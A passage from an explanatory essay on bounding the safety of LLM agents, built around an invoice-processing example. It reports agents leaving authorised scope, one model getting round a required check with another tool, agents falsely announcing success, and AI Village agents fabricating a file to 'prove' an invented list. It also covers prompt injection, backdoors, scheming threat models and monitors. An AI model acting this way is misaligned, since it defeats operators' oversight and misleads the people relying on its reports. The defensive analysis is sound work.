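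*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on authorised security tests of websites, with much worse results. The models kept to the stated scope in between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs, and more formal wording did not reliably improve this. The two studies are compatible because *ScopeBench* deliberately made the goal unreachable within the scope, while the coding agents could usually finish without leaving it. An invoice agent told to clear the inbox by Friday may face the same situation as the *ScopeBench* models whenever an invoice doesn't fit the ODD.

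Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the true rate was 22%.

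Training can reduce this error. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to match its stated confidence to the outcome of the task. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But this result comes from a simulated household, and an agent that is well calibrated there may be poorly calibrated when a supplier starts using a new kind of invoice.

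Evidence from outside the model looks more dependable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announced when they had finished a job in simulated phone apps. In 75.8% of their failures, the agents announced success. A detector that used only the sequence of app calls separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.95. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) proposes that a second model score each action, because companies usually can't inspect a commercial model's internal probabilities, and the model gives nearly the same answer each time they ask.

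The company can avoid much of this difficulty by writing its ODD as conditions that a simple program can check, such as the currency, the amount and whether the account number is already in its records. But the most important condition for preventing fraud may be that the supplier still controls its mailbox, and neither the agent nor the program can tell this from an email.

### Who controls the conditions

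A taxi influences its surroundings by choosing a route and by making other drivers brake, but it can't change the weather. An LLM agent has much more influence over the conditions in its own ODD. Suppose the invoice agent looks up a new supplier on the web, finds a convincing site and marks the supplier as "verified" in the company's records. A month later it reads that entry and concludes that the supplier is inside the ODD. The second check adds no evidence, because the agent itself wrote the entry that satisfies the condition.

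Agents can also leave their domain while trying to finish a task. The agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* often turned to a search engine when they got stuck, which could take them off the website they were supposed to use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required check by using a different tool. An agent that stores notes can also carry a mistake from one task into the next. During the coding tests with stated scopes, Qwen Code often tried to write to its memory files, and the task remained incomplete when the system denied permission.

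Bensalem and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can drift from the conditions it was certified for. Its environment may change, or the model may produce a kind of plan that nobody has seen before. The second can happen during a routine task, such as handling an ordinary invoice, so a monitor that tracks only the environment would miss it.

An opponent can choose the conditions too. A thief who knows that the ODD covers English PDFs for less than £5,000 will send an English PDF for £4,900. The agent is then inside its ODD, and every test result that supports the safety claim seems to apply. But those results describe an average. If e(x) is the error rate for invoices of type x and p(x) is the share of invoices of that type, normal traffic produces an error rate of

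Σ p(x) × e(x)

whereas a thief who finds the weakest type faces the largest e(x). Suppose 99% of invoices have a familiar layout, which the agent misreads 0.1% of the time, and 1% have a strange layout, which it misreads 20% of the time. The average error rate is about 0.3%, but the thief can use the strange layout every time and get 20%. Better estimates of how common each layout is would not help, so the company needs an attacker model alongside its ODD.

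A thief might even want the agent to leave its ODD. If the agent passes a hundred invoices to the finance team on the last day of the month because it can't read their attachments, the team may give an additional false one very little attention.

Other companies' agents make control even harder to establish. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their definition to single agents because it checks a plan against the wishes of one authorised person and cannot certify messages from other agents. Those messages can mislead an agent without containing any openly malicious instructions. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer to trace each instruction back to a verified human, but they haven't built it.

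### The case against and the case for

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, make the strongest general case against treating agents like conventional systems. They reviewed 50 papers and concluded that open agentic systems break four assumptions on which security engineers usually rely:

- Complete specification: engineers can define acceptable behaviour precisely before release. An agent's behaviour takes shape only as it works, from the model's output, retrieved text, tool results, memory and often vague requests.
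- Verification before release: tests and reviews can show whether a system is ready. No limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour with new inputs and new combinations of tools.
- Exceptional failure: a compromise is a rare event that engineers try to prevent. Operators of agents with broad powers and long chains of actions have to expect some compromises and manage them.
- Stable delegation: it is clear who gave whom permission to do what. An agent's authority passes from the user through the model, its memory and its tools to a computer, and its meaning can change at every step.

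The assumptions about specification and testing are also hard to meet for driving. Nobody can list everything that happens on a road, or drive enough miles to prove a car's safety by statistics alone. If those two objections were decisive, they would rule out the ODD for cars too. The other two objections are more specific to agents. A passenger sets a taxi's destination and a pedestrian normally can't change it, but the invoice agent reads the company's instructions and a stranger's email through the same model.

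The Gradient Institute adds that LLM agents, unlike self-driving cars, are general-purpose and have "jagged" capabilities, meaning they are very skilled in some areas and much less so in others. An agent that can interpret a complicated contract may still copy an account number from the wrong page. A list of subjects the agent is competent in could therefore be a poor guide to where it is safe.

These are good reasons to distrust an ODD that stands alone, and its most careful supporters agree. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons and others, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) treat the ODD as one of four parts of an agent's operating boundary, alongside the agent's degree of autonomy, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. They argue that all four are needed because an agent can do many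 more things than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points.

Their example is an agent that investigates payment problems at a bank. It may read records, analyse them, draft messages and update internal notes, with a person approving each material step. It may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank. If the vendor changes the model, the bank suspends the safety claim until it has tested the agent again. The claim also fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain, so the bank has to measure boundary detection.

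This seems the best use of the ODD for agents. It lets an auditor compare the bank's tests with the work the agent actually does. Without an ODD, the bank would have to defend the agent's behaviour everywhere, which is Khlaaf's original problem. But the draft reports no results from deployed agents, and although its test plan includes hidden instructions in outside material, it leaves the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. A bank that followed it would still need a separate argument about people who choose their inputs to deceive the agent.

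### Which agents meet most of the conditions

How well an ODD works depends mainly on who writes the material the agent reads. This is a rough assessment of four kinds of agent against the five conditions.

| Agent | Conditions predict performance | System can observe them | Nobody can manipulate them | Others' behaviour has limits | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches payments using a bank's own records | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
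| Fixes bugs in one code repository, without web access | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Handles emailed invoices | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Runs errands on the open web | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Sometimes |

The record-matching agent is most like the taxi. Its inputs have fixed fields, ordinary software can check them, and the agent can leave a difficult case for a person. But a customer may be able to type a message into a payment's reference field. The coding agent changes its surroundings with every edit and could weaken the tests that check its work, but the company can keep the real tests elsewhere and throw away a bad copy of the code.

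Platforms on which employees build their own agents don't fit into the table. Hsu and colleagues call the ODD of such a platform "open by construction", because its tools vary from session to session and its agents keep changing. They recommend making a claim about the most that any agent on the platform can do, and defining a separate ODD for each agent built there.

The company could bring its invoice agent closer to the top row by having suppliers enter the amount, account and order number in a web form, so the agent never reads an email or attachment. The agent would be less useful for sorting out disputes, and a thief with a supplier's password could still fill in the form.

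## Agents inside enterprises and on the open internet

The company can require a supplier to use its web form only if it has some authority over how the supplier sends invoices. The Gradient Institute sorts agent deployments by the authority the parties have in common. Its three settings differ in the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

| Setting | What a company can assume about the other agents | Who can enforce it | Who can test the whole system |
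|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | They have the instructions and permissions it gave them | The organisation | The organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | Their owners have accepted the rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform or agreement for dealings between them | The members together, if the rules provide for it |
| No common authority exists | Only what it can verify | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Nobody |

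A company's setting depends on where it deploys an agent, not on how capable the agent is, and it is easy to misjudge. The Gradient Institute warns that a system built for human suppliers or customers may look internal, but one of them may then start using an agent without telling anyone. The invoice agent reads emails from anybody and checks details on the web, so it operates where no common authority exists, although the finance team probably thinks of it as office software.

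### One organisation governs every agent

A less exposed version of the invoice agent reads only invoices that staff have scanned. It queries a purchasing agent to check that each order exists and sends a ledger agent the entries to record. The company configures all three agents, so it can make them exchange fixed fields instead of free text, log what each one does, and shut them all down.

The company can also test the agents together, which matters because agents that work well separately can fail as a group. The purchasing agent might fill in a missing order number with the most likely one, and the invoice agent might treat that guess as confirmed. The Gradient Institute cites a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. The company can look for such failures by running copies of all three agents in a sandbox, giving them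 contradictory records, and cutting one off halfway through a job.

These tests can never cover every situation, because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The company also has to repeat each test, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Adding another agent as a checker is of limited help, because it may make the same mistake as the first. In a comparison of more than 350 language models that the Gradient Institute cites, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that pays whenever two models agree on the account number could therefore miss many of the cases in which both are wrong.

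### How outsiders reach inside a company

The company in this example controls every agent but not everything the agents read. An invoice from outside the company can contain hidden instructions, and scanning it doesn't remove them.

Such instructions can change who is able to contact the agent. The security company Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, set up a new chat connection and accept messages from the attacker's Telegram bot. If the company using the agent had a boundary statement that listed email as the agent's only channel, the statement would have become false without anyone at the company changing a setting.

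Third parties can also affect an agent through the software it uses. A coding agent installs packages that strangers wrote, and other agents download "skills", which are instructions for particular jobs. The Gradient Institute describes research in which attackers hid commands in the documentation of such skills and got past the defences of four major agent frameworks. Outsiders can also influence the underlying model. In another experiment the institute cites, poisoning a small share of a model's fine-tuning data left a backdoor that survived later training. Every company that builds on such a model inherits the backdoor.

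Vendors of ordinary office software now add agents to their products, so a company may acquire agents that nobody there decided to deploy. Contracts can require notice of changes, but the vendor still decides what an update contains.

A company's own staff can act for a third party, knowingly or not. An employee may paste a customer's document into an agent, or take a bribe. Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, with British government guidance on insider threats. They realised they had overlooked the possibilities that the AI agent might influence employees or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems.

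### What RobotCorp relies on but does not assure

RobotCorp's coding agent would use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The safety case lists five things that it relies on but does not assure: the internet, the law, the base model, the company's corporate functions and the person who makes the decision.

RobotCorp is more open than most companies would be about how much it takes on trust, but its argument needs to state what it requires of the internet, not just name it. RobotCorp might only need a package with a certain publisher's signature to have come from that publisher, rather than the whole internet to be safe. Somebody can check that assumption, and it can turn out to be false.

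One of RobotCorp's planned controls takes this approach. Before new code enters the product, several tools running on machines that the agent can't alter check the code and verify where its packages came from. The internet stays outside the assured system, but RobotCorp inspects what arrives from it. This is better than trying to assure the source, although Barrett and colleagues still list the evidence for the control as "to be gathered".

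The base model is harder to inspect. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to state the conditions under which a safety claim about a model holds and what the customer must do to maintain them, as makers of railway components do. Without such a statement, RobotCorp assumes that the model may be working against it. Its attacker model assumes an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, has read all the code and the review procedures, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. It also assumes that the agent cannot alter the checking tools' environment or the record that links each change to an approved request. RobotCorp has to enforce those two limits itself, but it no longer has to assume that the supplied model is benign.

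Its treatment of human attackers is much thinner. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance between human malice, the agent's mistakes and the agent's scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

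Barrett and colleagues develop only the part on scheming and leave the other two parts to separate safety cases outside their project. Three-quarters of the permitted risk, including all the risk from deliberate attacks by outsiders, therefore depends on arguments that nobody has made yet. That is reasonable in a research trial, but they say that in a real project it might mean the team had focused on the wrong risks. They use the case to decide whether to fund more work on the controls, not whether to deploy the agent.

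Some attacks don't fit the division. Suppose a stranger publishes a package containing hidden instructions, and the coding agent follows them and weakens a robot's speed limit. Barrett and colleagues assign a harm with several causes to whichever cause dominates, though they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases. The rule would probably assign this harm to human malice, but the controls most likely to catch the bad code are in the part on scheming. The teams responsible for the two safety cases could each believe the other had dealt with the attack. RobotCorp should make one team accountable for attacks made through the agent.

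### Several organisations share rules

The company could instead move its invoices to a platform that suppliers' agents must join. Suppliers would accept the platform's terms, and the platform's software would check each member's identity, enforce a message format and keep a common log. The Gradient Institute compares such arrangements to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both work within an international framework.

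The company can now assume that an invoice comes from a member's account and that a named body will settle disputes. It still can't assume that a member's agent will keep its owner's promises, because the agent interprets them as it works. Companies also have little experience with agents dealing with each other. Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, for example, but the suppliers' negotiators are currently human.

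Shared rules usually provide a remedy after something goes wrong, and that remedy can be slow. In one of the Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

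The rules can also fail to protect people who never agreed to them. Sellers' agents may each learn, without communicating, that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Prices then settle above the competitive level. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, according to a study that the Gradient Institute cites. Drivers paid for that increase. A safety case that counts only losses to a platform's members would miss this kind of harm, so it also has to count losses to the members' customers.

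### The joint evaluation gap

The company and a supplier can each test their own agent, but neither can copy the other's agent into a sandbox or read its instructions. So neither can test the system that the two agents form. The Gradient Institute calls this the joint evaluation gap.

Suppose the invoice agent treats the "due date" as the day to send a payment, while a supplier's agent treats it as the day the money must arrive. Both agents pass their owners' tests, and the platform accepts the messages because the field contains a valid date. Once they start trading, every payment arrives a day or two late. The supplier's agent adds late fees, and the invoice agent disputes them because its records show it paid on time.

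The company can look for such problems by building imitation suppliers. The Gradient Institute suggests that these could be copies of the company's own agent, which is cheap and may reveal some failures, such as two agents that keep asking each other for confirmation. But the copies would all read "due date" the same way, so this misunderstanding could never occur in the test.

Imitation supplier agents built on different models, with different instructions and goals, would make a better test. The company would still have to guess what real suppliers tell their agents, and a supplier that rewards its agent for collecting money early has no reason to mention it. The supplier may also change its agent after the test. A good result shows that the invoice agent works with agents like the imitations, but the company can't measure how closely the imitations resemble real suppliers' agents.

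Joint tests would be stronger evidence. The platform could provide a test environment and require every member to enter its agent. With 50 members, the platform would have 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of agents to test. If every member updated its agent once a month and the platform retested each updated agent with the other 49, it would run 2,450 paired tests a month, not counting groups of three. It would have to choose which tests to run, perhaps starting with the pairs that exchange the most money.

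Members may resist shared testing, since a realistic test could show competitors how their agents negotiate. An agent might also behave well in the test but differently when real money is involved. The Gradient Institute reports that methods for shared testing are still under development. Until they are ready, a company on such a platform should list the members whose agents it has tested with its own, with the test dates, and set lower payment limits for the rest.

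### No common authority exists

The Gradient Institute assumes by default that any counterparty on the open internet "may be adversarial and exploitative", however cooperative it seems at first, because an adversary can behave well for as long as it is useful. Language models are also poor at noticing deception. In a version of Werewolf, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the time, although the game is roughly balanced for competent people.

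Under this default, the company can believe its suppliers are honest and the invoice agent can still pay them, but the safety argument can't depend on their honesty. For example, a message saying "we have changed banks" can trigger a check of the new account, but it can't count as evidence that the account is genuine.

The default protects the company much better than it protects the people the company deals with. If an honest supplier's agent writes an odd message, the supplier may wait weeks for its money, or the invoice agent may report it for fraud. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about how the agent treats parties it doesn't trust, including how a person at the supplier can get a wrong decision corrected.

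One of the two ways the Gradient Institute offers to work under these conditions is to narrow the agent's job until a hostile message can do little harm. The invoice agent might only copy the amount, account and order number into fixed fields, and leave the decision to pay to ordinary software. Companies the institute consulted already tend to limit public-facing agents to narrow, high-volume work of this kind. The drawback is that somebody else has to settle disputes and look for new suppliers.

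If the company wants the agent to do those jobs as well, it needs a way to decide which strangers to deal with. The Gradient Institute's other option is for companies to adopt common standards voluntarily and use shared services that check identities and record past conduct.

### Identity and reputation

An identity system would give each agent a credential linking it to a responsible person or company. The cryptographic standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, and Let's Encrypt helped solve it by issuing free security certificates automatically. The Gradient Institute thinks a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the task.

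A perfect credential would show the company who answers for an agent, and so whom to sue or exclude, but a properly identified supplier could still send a false invoice. Stolen credentials are another problem, because everyone who might accept one has to learn that it is no longer valid. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

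Reputation systems depend on identity, because without it a cheat can return under a new name or invent many satisfied customers. Researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found more than 1.5 million agents but could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. If each agent's review counted equally, a single owner could outvote dozens of real customers. The Gradient Institute adds that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise reports about others. It found no reputation system in use that had solved both problems.

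A patient fraudster could defeat even an accurate reputation system. After honestly completing 200 orders worth £50 each (£10,000 in total), perhaps at a profit, the fraudster would have a perfect record and could take a £40,000 advance payment and disappear. The company could limit the damage by refusing to risk much more on one deal than the counterparty has honoured in previous ones, so a good reputation would raise the payment limit gradually but never remove it.

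Some identity checks for agents are already in commercial use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Mastercard could do this because its network already had members, contracts and rules for disputes. Agent Pay brings shared rules to purchases on the open web, but it doesn't help when a stranger outside the network emails an invoice.

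### Governed markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), arguing that people should design markets for agents before they emerge on their own. They call these markets "sandbox economies" and distinguish them partly by how easily events inside can affect the human economy. Auctions could allocate scarce resources, and "mission economies" could direct many agents towards a common goal. The Gradient Institute draws on this work for several controls it suggests, such as quotas, automatic trading halts, and proofs that show an agent has enough money without revealing its balance.

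With voluntary identity and reputation systems, each company gathers what it can about a counterparty and decides whether to take the risk. In a governed market, the rules apply to every transaction, and the operator can slow or stop trading. For example, the operator might hold each large payment for a day so that someone at the company has time to notice a mistake. An invoice agent's boundary would be easier to state in a governed market because someone other than the company would enforce part of it.

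A governed market creates the common authority that the open internet lacks, but someone has to run it, and the members have to trust whoever does. Fraudsters can stay outside, so a company that joins but still accepts invoices by email remains exposed to them there. The Gradient Institute notes that more capable agents get better deals in negotiations, and that their owners could spend the profits on more computing power and increase their advantage. Nobody has tried mission economies at scale. Governed markets seem most promising for firms that trade with each other often enough to make membership worthwhile, and much less so for one-off dealings with strangers.

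### Environments that agents build

Agents also help build the environment other agents work in. They commonly reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering agents functions such as searching a database or sending a payment. The Gradient Institute says that signs of AI authorship on these servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and infers that agents increasingly fill the directories that other agents use.

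The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers. They compare servers created in January 2025 with those created in February 2026. Among all the servers in the study, the AI-assisted share was 28%. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its public records contained at least one sign of a coding agent within 30 days of its creation, such as a settings file or a co-author credit. This misses unlabelled AI help and includes projects that a person carefully designed and checked. The study therefore shows that agents help write most new tool servers, but not that they decide which tools to build or that they publish them without human involvement.

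The speed at which tools now appear is a bigger concern than AI authorship, which doesn't by itself make a tool dangerous. The number of public tools rose about 36-fold in those 13 months, and careful human review is unlikely to have grown as fast. Claude accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, so a mistake that one coding agent tends to make could appear in thousands of tools. The tools are also becoming more consequential. Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

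Agents can change their surroundings even without a payment tool. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Village agents have since set up a public contact page for outside agents and listed themselves in agent directories.

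A safety test is run in the environment as it exists at the time, and agents can change that environment quickly. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, then six months later competes with dozens for the same slots. A company whose invoice agent looks up suppliers in a public directory should record which directory it used in testing. It should not treat several matching entries as independent if one agent could have written them all.

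### The invoice agent's three boundary statements

Each column below is a boundary statement for one version of the invoice agent. "Gone" marks an assumption the company could make for the previous version but can't make for this one.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices covered | Those that staff have scanned | Those that members submit through the platform | Any that reach the public email address |
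| Text in the invoices | May be false or hostile | May be false or hostile | May be false or hostile |
| Control of other agents | The company sets their permissions and can stop them | **Gone.** Their owners have accepted the platform's terms | **Gone.** They may follow no rules at all |
| Identity | The company identifies every agent | The platform identifies each member | **Gone.** A name or address proves nothing without a separate check |
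| Meaning of terms | The company defines every field | The platform defines the main terms, but agents may apply them differently | **Gone.** The company checks its own reading of each invoice |
| Tools and directories | The company approves each one | The platform's operator maintains the shared ones | **Gone.** They may have changed since the last test |
| Tests of the whole system | The company has tested all the agents together | **Gone.** The company has tested with named members on stated dates | **Gone.** The company has tested only with imitations and hired attackers |
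| Reversing a mistake | The company can correct its records and cancel an order between its own agents | **Gone.** The company can use the platform's dispute process | **Gone.** The company treats every payment to an outsider as final |

The row on invoice text is the same in every column because even the least exposed version of the agent reads text written by strangers. Payments to an outside supplier may also be hard to recover in all three settings, even if the company can correct its own records.

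A company might use all three arrangements at once, scanning some invoices and receiving others through a platform or by email. If one agent handles them all and keeps notes, a sentence in a stranger's email can affect how it treats a platform member's invoice the next day. The company then has to use the right-hand column for every invoice, or run separate agents that share neither memory nor files.

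## Limiting the agent's actions instead of its surroundings

The company can limit what its invoice agent is able to do after reading hostile text, even though no boundary statement can keep such text out of an agent that accepts email from the public. For example, the payment system accepts only accounts confirmed by telephone. This kind of restriction, enforced by something outside the model, is called an action limit.

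An operator can build a safety argument on action limits that assumes almost nothing about outsiders. It has four premises:

1. The operator has identified the harmful action.
2. Every route to that action passes through an enforced check.
3. The check does not depend on the model's judgement.
4. Outsiders cannot alter the check.

If all four are true, nobody can use the agent to perform the action, whatever they write to it. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a version of this in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*. In their example, a client hires an agent to look for weaknesses in its website. The contract lets the agent read pages on the client's own domain, up to 10,000 requests in total, and send its findings only to the operator. A monitor checks each request against the contract and the record of earlier requests before the agent can send it. If a page redirects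 the agent to another company's site, the monitor blocks the next request, whether the agent is following the redirect by mistake or because of a prompt injection. The proof covers every possible model, including one that is trying to break the contract.

The proof still assumes that the monitor works and sees every effect the agent has. These assumptions concern the operator's own software, which engineers can inspect and repair, so they are a much better basis for a safety case than assumptions about a stranger's intentions.

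### Deciding what the agent may do

Finding the harmful actions requires a method, because the people an agent might harm are often not present to point them out. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt a hazard analysis from aviation. They list everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. They then look for agent behaviour that could cause the loss and write a rule against it. For example, an honest supplier values its reputation and could lose it if the invoice agent emails the supplier's customers and accuses it of fraud. The rule might be that the agent can't email a supplier's customers at all.

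The oldest general rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox and propose payments, so under this rule it would not have permission to read the managing director's mail or add new payees.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to each tool call, the structured request with which an agent asks for an action. A call to pay an invoice, for example, would contain an account number and an amount, and ordinary software can compare both with a rule. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. To limit reliance on the model, a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old rules with the new ones. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions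 and holds changes that widen them until someone approves.

Suppose the agent starts with permission to read one invoice and pay any confirmed supplier. Once the model has identified the supplier that sent the invoice, it proposes allowing payments only to that supplier, and the solver accepts. If hidden text in the invoice then causes the model to propose a new payee, the solver detects that this would widen the agent's permissions and waits.

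Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. In this test, Shi and colleagues had the system automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. With automatic approval, the measured 1.0% depends partly on the model's judgement, so a safety case can't treat it as a guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects to letting a model update the rules, because hostile text may lead it to relax them.

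A company can avoid the problem by writing the rules itself in advance. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such fixed rules symbolic guardrails. They examined 126 requirements for an airline's booking agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records, and judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of them. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. A language model wrote many of the medical requirements, so the proportion may differ for a hospital's own rules.

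When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. With the guardrails they broke none, because the software rejects every call that breaks a rule. The guardrails also didn't make the agents less useful. GPT-5 completed 70% of the airline tasks with guardrails and 68% without, and its success rate on the in-car tasks rose from 59% to 72%. Hong and colleagues think that the error message from a blocked call helps the agent try something better.

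The other 33 requirements are harder because they concern meaning. No simple check can reliably detect an invented fact or an unsuitable tone. In the invoice example, software can restrict who receives an email but can't verify an accusation of fraud in it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing some of these requirements with cruder ones that software can check. The invoice agent might choose from six approved messages and fill in only the invoice number and date, while a person writes anything about fraud. If the company wants the agent to write freely, it can have a second model check the text, but then it needs evidence of how often that model errs and how well it resists attacks.

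Researchers have often left the harmful action undefined. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety or security requirements, while another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A good score on such a test gives an operator little help with the first premise.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

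Databases once had a weakness much like prompt injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that engineers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text, so that the text couldn't run as a command, rather than by getting better at detecting suspicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so for agents the separation has to happen outside the model.

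*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes Prudentia, which uses labels on data to limit what an agent can do. Software marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also untrusted. For example, an email from outside goes into a sealed container. The planning model can see that the container exists but can't see the text, though it can use a second, isolated model to extract something from it. If the planning model opens the container, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. Before each consequential action, the software checks the labels, and it blocks the action or asks a person if the decision is based on untrusted data.

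The invoice agent could therefore decide to pay an invoice without reading it, and take the account number from the company's own records. The amount is harder to handle because it comes from the invoice and so remains untrusted. The company could allow a payment only when the amount matches its purchase order, and send the rest to a person. That would work for most routine invoices, but an agent that never reads the supplier's side can't settle a dispute over damaged goods.

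Kolluri and colleagues' results show the same difference between tasks. On WASP, a test in which browser agents comment or vote on posts, attacks succeeded against ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases and never against Prudentia. The WASP tasks didn't require agents to act on what the posts said. More of AgentDojo's tasks depend on outside text, and there Prudentia, running on the model o3-mini, completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

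Labels also don't protect against the model's own errors. If the isolated model reads £1,250 as £12,500, the figure is correctly labelled "untrusted", but the company still has to check it against the purchase order to catch the mistake.

### Limits on amounts and totals

A payment limit is the simplest action limit, and for the company's own money probably the most valuable. Suppose the payment system refuses any payment above £5,000 and stops for the day after £20,000. If the finance team reviews all payments every two days, the most that can leave the account before somebody looks is

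2 × £20,000 = £40,000

This figure does not depend on how often suppliers make mistakes or how skilled thieves are. It is the same whether a supplier mistypes an invoice, someone hijacks the agent, or the model misreads a decimal point.

The agent can still make bad payments within the limit. Suppose a fraudulent supplier has a real bank account, which the finance team confirmed by telephone, and has persuaded a manager to sign a purchase order. It then invoices the company £4,800 for work it never did. The invoice passes every check and the company pays. If this happened every week for a year, the company would lose £249,600 without ever reaching its daily limit. The two-day review keeps the loss to £40,000 only if the reviewers recognise the fraud, and to do that they need to know whether the supplier did the work. The company could set a yearly total for each supplier and ask the manager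 who ordered the work to confirm that it is finished, but the manager can be deceived too.

Limits can also hurt third parties. A burst of false invoices could use up the daily allowance and leave honest suppliers waiting, so the company might reserve part of the allowance for suppliers with a long record.

Limits on totals are useful for more than money, because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service and restarts it so often that nobody can use it. RATION enforces limits stated in the user's request, such as an approved recipient, a maximum for each transfer, or a total number of emails. It also learns a threshold for the number of tool calls, set at the level that 95% of past tasks stayed within. When the agent exceeds this threshold, RATION pauses the agent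 and prompts it to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half. After five pauses the threshold is about 7.6 times its original level, so a safety case should treat it as a warning and rely only on the limits stated in the request.

Counting doesn't catch every harmful combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so that step passes when checked on its own.

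Hossain and colleagues propose recording where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, and a monitor compares that history with the user's original restriction before anything leaves. When the monitor could block actions automatically, harmful actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of attacked runs with one small model. In a separate test, the monitor recognised 86.2% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% when they removed the links between files. An operator that adopts this approach has to keep complete records and account for the violations the monitor misses.

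### What the limits cost

The studies disagree sharply about how much usefulness an agent loses.

| Study | Restriction, test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn* | Progent on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
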